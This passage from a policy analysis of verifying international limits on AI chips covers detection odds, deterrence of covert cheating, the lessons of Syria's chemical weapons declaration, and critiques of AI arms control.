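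Repeating a check has the same limitation. Three independent checks, each with a 30 percent chance of detecting the chips, would together have a 66 percent chance. But if purchase records missed the chips this year because a front company bought them, reading the same records next year will miss them too. A new check adds most when a cheat would need a different trick to beat it, so fab instruments and gate searches work better together than two databases that the same ministry fills in.

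Baker and colleagues add that a sensible cheater will choose the route where detection is least likely. If inspectors had a 79 percent chance of finding a secret site but only a 20 percent chance of noticing rented civilian chips, the army would rent chips, and spending more on satellites to find secret sites would be a waste.

### Deterring a state that wants to stay hidden

A 79 percent chance of detection may be enough if Country A has a lot to lose. Cankaya borrows an argument about "covert adversaries" from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but wants nobody to know. It has no reason to cheat when:

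chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose Country A values a hidden cluster at 100 points and would lose 200 points if caught. At a 79 percent chance of detection, its expected loss is 158 points, so cheating isn't worthwhile. At 30 percent, its expected loss is only 60 points, so cheating is worthwhile unless the loss from being caught exceeds 333 points.

Inspectors are more likely to expose a hidden cluster the longer it operates. If it had an independent 5 percent chance of exposure each month, the chance of exposure within two years would be 71 percent.

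Doubt about the evidence weakens deterrence. If half of all detections ended in inconclusive arguments about damaged seals, the effective chance of detection would drop from 79 to about 40 percent, and the expected cost would drop to 80. Cankaya also notes that a state can test its tricks on a copy of the inspectors' equipment and use only those that work reliably. The assumed 5 percent monthly chance of detection would then be too high.

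The argument also assumes that the state cares about being caught. An army preparing for war next month might not.

### Syria's unfinished declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped destroy all of them. But from 2014 onward, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's checks, found gaps in the declaration. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reported in May that the declaration still could not be considered accurate and complete. Of 26 issues raised since 2014, 19 were still open.

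Syria's government could leave questions unanswered for years, and losing its vote at the OPCW was a small penalty while it was fighting for its survival. In July 2020, the OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the gaps. Syria completed none of the required steps. In April 2021, after the organisation had found that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine, members suspended Syria's voting rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*.

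The inspectors' doubts were confirmed only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and the new authorities let them visit undeclared places and interview former weapons experts. The OPCW had information about more than 100 possible sites, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. In May 2026 its team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria then added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to its declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, and OPCW members restored its rights in July. In November inspectors identified equipment probably connected with making or using the weapons, the OPCW's director-general said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

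Delay also damaged the evidence. Syria's foreign minister said land mines, wrecked sites and missing records were holding up the work. In one case, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site the authorities had already reported to the OPCW. Inspectors who find undeclared chips should therefore seal them the same day, even when the host government is friendly.

Finding the weapons did not end the argument either. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that Russia's delegate to the Security Council questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself". For chips, the parties could limit such disputes by agreeing beforehand on the tests and two laboratories to run them.

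If Country A's baseline still had 19 open questions after 12 years, its rival would have tolerated an unknown stock of chips for all 12. Each open question therefore needs a deadline and a penalty that grows until the question is resolved.

### The claim that China would sign in order to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Washington-area think tank, argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that China wants AI arms control because it intends to break the rules. They expect American law to make the United States comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that China did not. They add that slowing everyone else down would help China catch up, since it is behind. They consider verification nearly impossible because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon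 with "no inspectable change in inventory".

That last point is correct about models but doesn't apply to a cap on chips, because inspectors check the chip inventory itself, and replacing capped chips with uncapped ones changes that inventory.

The charge of bad faith is harder to dismiss, and Syria's record supports it. Assad's government signed under pressure and lied from the first declaration. But it still gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the inspectors knew early that something was missing. Verification is meant for parties that might cheat. Cankaya's design, for instance, assumes that a government and all its companies are colluding. Dodge and Hochberg are right that the two sides would not be equally exposed, since the press would be more likely to discover a secret American cluster than a secret Chinese one. A fair agreement would therefore have to rely mainly on evidence that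 doesn't depend on a free press, such as suppliers' records, gate teams and sampling.

They also say that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing, and that the Soviet record was little better. But there is a Soviet counterexample. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow an early-warning radar. The Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites. The United States kept pressing, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down. The admission took six years and came under a reforming leader, so the case is only modestly reassuring.

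Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China chips and chipmaking tools. They admit that current controls leak, and they cite estimates that the West's hold on key technologies will last only five to ten years. Denial also doesn't show what the Chinese army already has. The United States could keep its export controls while it tested an agreement. The history they describe is a good reason to set penalties in advance, but anyone who doubts that Washington would ever apply those penalties should agree with their conclusion.

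### The loop between assurance and secrecy

In the War on the Rocks essay *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that governments could ask for too much verification. Inspections reveal secrets, so the inspected state restricts access. The restrictions leave doubt, which domestic opponents use to demand more access, and those demands renew the fear of spying. Better analysis software makes this worse because a rival can infer more from the same data, including data it stored years ago. Improving the monitoring technology can therefore make agreement harder.

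Daley's example is an agreement to declare and monitor large training runs, for which inspectors might need network traffic and details of the work. Inspectors need much less for a defense exemption, because the test bench reports only whether a chip is within the cap. A rival could therefore infer less, but would still learn something from the size and growth of the pool.

New START also suggests that the loop is avoidable, because the limits on what inspectors could see never led to a larger quota of visits. But counting warheads is a well-established technique, and nobody has inspected a classified computer hall under a treaty.

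Daley's warning applies most strongly to the search for undeclared sites, since a government can always imagine a better-hidden bunker. Daley compares this to the test-ban talks, in which opponents pointed out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. The method was real, but its practical value depended on assumptions that each side chose to suit its case.

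Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected side can check what leaves the building, and requiring anyone who demands new access to support the demand with tested evidence. For Country A, that evidence could come from a joint exercise in which one team tries to hide 10,000 H100-equivalents and another tries to find them. If the searchers succeeded, a politician could not block the agreement just by describing a clever hiding place. Test-ban scientists did similar joint work for two decades before the 1996 treaty. Daley says AI needs much shorter cycles, and he expects his remedies only to slow the loop.

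### When a violation comes to light late

Catching a hidden cluster early deprives the cheating state of its gain, so a lower chance of detection is enough to deter it. With the same gain of 100 and penalty of 200, the chance must exceed one in three if the state loses the gain when caught, and one in two if it keeps the gain. Once a model is trained, the state can keep it even if caught, because someone can copy it to a disk before inspectors arrive. Daley says that finding a training run after this point provides "information, not a warning".

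The other parties would first need to know who was responsible for the discrepancy. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at who reported it. If Country A's government tells the inspectorate about a contractor's secret cluster, the contractor probably acted alone. If inspectors find 10 megawatts of undeclared computing on an army base, the government can hardly claim it didn't know.

The other parties could then demand the chips, and inspectors could confirm that they were destroyed. The parties could also demand that Country A delete the model, but nobody could verify that it had deleted every copy. Ending the exemption would be more useful, because monitoring at D1 to D5 would make it harder to run the model at scale on known computers.

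A rival could also stop observing the cap and reinstall any uncapped chips it still had in sealed storage. Cutting off supplies would hurt a state that imports its chips, but Country A has a fab, so suppliers would also have to withhold memory, spare parts and maintenance for its lithography machines.

Baker and colleagues also list sanctions, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks. These would harm both sides, and ideally the threat of them would be enough.

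A government that has not prepared milder responses to a violation may end up leaving the treaty. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, five years after accusing Russia of a violation. The withdrawal also freed Russia from the treaty's limits. Daley recommends graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access, that a government could impose within days of a finding.
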